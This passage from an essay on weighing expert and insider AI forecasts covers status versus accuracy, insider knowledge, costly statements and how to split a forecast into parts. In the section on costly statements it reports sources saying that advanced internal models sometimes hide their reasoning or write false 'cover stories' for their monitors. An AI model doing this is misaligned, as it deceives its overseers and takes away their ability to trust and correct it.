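Experts' status was a poor guide to their accuracy. After the discussion, the correlation between status and error ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, with negative figures meaning that respected experts were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a modest advantage would have been easy to miss. Five of the six final correlations were negative, and the average was about −0.2, which would mean that status accounted for roughly 5% of the differences in accuracy.

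Discussion helped accuracy more than status did. Accuracy improved in every workshop after people compared answers, and several of the most experienced members of a group of frog specialists improved a great deal. Each group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its most respected member, although in one workshop that person did slightly better.

The questions in this study were about known facts in the life sciences, so they don't directly test forecasts of technology. Burgman and colleagues also note that experts generally beat lay people within their own subject, and that judgment improves with experience where feedback is quick and clear, as in weather forecasting. They measured standing by things like publications and years of work, not scored forecasts, so the result doesn't count against using track records. It does suggest that an outsider who wants one good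 estimate should average the views of a varied group that has discussed the question, instead of searching for its most eminent member.

### What insiders know that others don't

Averaging won't help if one person in the group has seen something the rest have not. In 2024, Narayanan and colleagues argued that such private knowledge matters less than people think. Insiders could see how unreleased models performed, but so many companies were close to the leaders, some of them publishing their models for anyone to use, that the advantage was "at most a few months", which is minor in a three-year forecast. Insiders had also long hinted that the public would be alarmed if it knew what they knew. When whistleblowers came forward, they were mostly speculating like everyone else, although they did reveal new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

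Six months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, had made what sounds like the opposite claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, could see what was coming. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

But he also said the essay rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He mainly extended trends. The computing power used in training was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. He wrote that seeing this "isn't actually that hard". So his few hundred people had mostly drawn a different conclusion from evidence anyone could find, and a reader could assess the argument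 without taking his word for anything.

Aschenbrenner's other reason for trusting the group was that they were the smartest people he had ever met. Burgman's workshops are a reason to give this little weight, and the group talked to one another so much that their errors will be correlated. Aschenbrenner wrote that whether they were right about the next few years "remains to be seen". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts for specific dates, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Working in an AI laboratory presumably taught him more about the first two.

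TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* described a growing gulf between what insiders were seeing and what the public heard. But OpenAI had announced some of the article's examples, its models' scores on very hard science questions, so this gulf, too, depended at least partly on who was paying attention.

By late 2026 insiders had a stronger claim to know things that outsiders didn't. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before the announcement, someone with access to that model could have learned that such a proof was within reach, while everyone else was guessing from weaker models.

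The size of the lead varies. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on its Claude Mythos 5 but a smaller leap than an earlier model had been, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The lead seems to have helped more at OpenAI. Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the company's Codex agent, as saying that having Astra before anyone else raised his team's productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. People misjudge their own productivity, as METR's programmers did, but outsiders can check a launch date.

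Competitors still catch up quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months. These figures are consistent with the estimate of a few months, but they compare only public models, so they can't show how far ahead the unreleased ones are.

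In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives two reasons to expect private information to become more valuable. As progress speeds up, the same delay between private use and public release will mean a larger difference in ability. The delay may also grow, because a public release requires safeguards, legal work and product design that a company doesn't need when it uses a model for its own research. Patel has a reason to stress the gap, since he is arguing for a rule that would stop companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. But his first point is hard to dispute if progress is accelerating.

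The value of a lead also depends on the length of the forecast. Six months of advance knowledge covers half of a one-year forecast but only a sixth of a three-year forecast. If progress doubled in speed, an insider would learn as much from a six-month lead as from a one-year lead before. An outsider should therefore give insiders considerable weight on what AI will be able to do next spring, and much less on what it will do in 2035.

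Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2024 outsiders knew that several laboratories had trained larger models without releasing them, but did not know why. Narayanan and colleagues could only list possibilities, such as technical faults or disappointing results, though somebody at each company knew the answer. Insiders are more useful for answering specific questions about what has already happened, such as whether a training run failed, than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

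### Statements that cost something

American courts sometimes admit second-hand evidence of a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The same idea explains why the insider's "not soon" was so informative in the example. But an outsider has to work out what the speaker's interest is. Ilya Sutskever's remark that the age of scaling was over suited his new start-up, for example, though it might have looked like a confession. People also have interests besides money. Someone who has spent years warning about AI has a reputation that could suffer if AI turns out to be harmless.

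The employees who spoke to Mills said their companies' best models might never be safe to release. That claim could reduce their employers' revenue and the value of their own shares, so it deserves more weight than praise would. But they risked less by speaking anonymously, and the most worried employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter. If many of the two dozen sources had discussed the problem with one another, their testimony also amounts to fewer than two dozen independent opinions.

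Outsiders should give more weight to insiders' reports about the present than to their forecasts. Sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Few people outside the companies could report this. One researcher also predicted that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, but the researcher's job gives outsiders less reason to accept that prediction without hearing the argument.

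Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of belief than words. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delay is more persuasive than the stated willingness, though the company is the source for both. Patel looks for a mismatch between words and conduct. He argues that if a company won't release a model because it doesn't trust its safeguards, using that model to build a more powerful successor is even more dangerous than releasing it. A company that does so either trusts the model more than its warnings suggest or is accepting a very large risk.

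Even a costly action shows only that someone is sincere. Many people in crypto, for example, invested their savings in it because they believed in it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner founded Situational Awareness LP, a firm that invests in companies that AI may help or harm. That suggests he meant what he wrote, but it also gives him a reason to want other investors to agree.

Leaving a company can also be costly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Few people would give up that much to promote a view they didn't hold. His refusal is strong evidence that he had lost confidence in how the company would behave, but hardly any evidence about when AGI will arrive. His scored forecasts are a much better guide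 to that.

Other departures are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, relates his account that he was dismissed for seeking outside experts' comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking. A dismissed employee may have a grievance, and one who starts a business replaces the old interest with a new one. People who resign in protest are also a selected group. If 25 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave and all 25 are alarmed, the outsider learns very little about the other 975. People who leave are most useful when they describe things they saw, such as a skipped test or a broken promise, that other people or documents can confirm.

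### Splitting a forecast into parts

Most predictions about technology combine several claims, and the person making the prediction is rarely the best judge of every claim. An outsider can separate the claims and take each one to the people best placed to judge it.

| Part of the forecast | Whom to ask | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology does now | Insiders who have seen the results | Whether outsiders can repeat the test, and what the company left out |
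| What it will do in the next year or two | Insiders and neighbouring experts | Their records on similar claims, and what simple trends predict |
| How fast people will adopt it | Application experts and customers | Figures on actual use, and whether they gain from the old way or the new one |
| Whether its effects will be good | The people who will live with them | Who gains, who loses, and whether the losers had a say |

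Suppose an AI executive predicts that within two years AI will do most of the work of junior analysts at banks, and that everyone will be better off. An outsider can ask the executive's company how often its current model makes mistakes in financial analysis, and ask to see its failures as well as its successes. A computer scientist with no shares in the company can help her judge whether the error rate is likely to fall far enough in that time.

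A banker can explain what else junior analysts do, who answers to the regulator for a mistake, and where senior bankers would come from if banks stopped hiring junior ones. But he may be wrong too. Maersk and the Australian stock exchange knew their own businesses and still expected too much of blockchains. It would be sensible to ask people at several banks, including one that tried the software and gave it up.

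Whether everyone would be better off is only partly a factual question. An economist can estimate the effects on wages and prices, but how to weigh cheaper banking against a lost career depends on what people value, and building the model gives the executive no special authority on that.

The outsider can then combine the factual parts of the forecast by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose she sees a 70% chance that AI will be able to do the work within two years and, if it can, a 20% chance that banks will have handed most of it over by then. The whole forecast has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. If another insider persuaded her to raise the first figure to 90%, the total would rise only to 18%. Raising the second to 40% after talking to the bankers would double the total to 28%, so for this forecast she would do better to spend her time with them.
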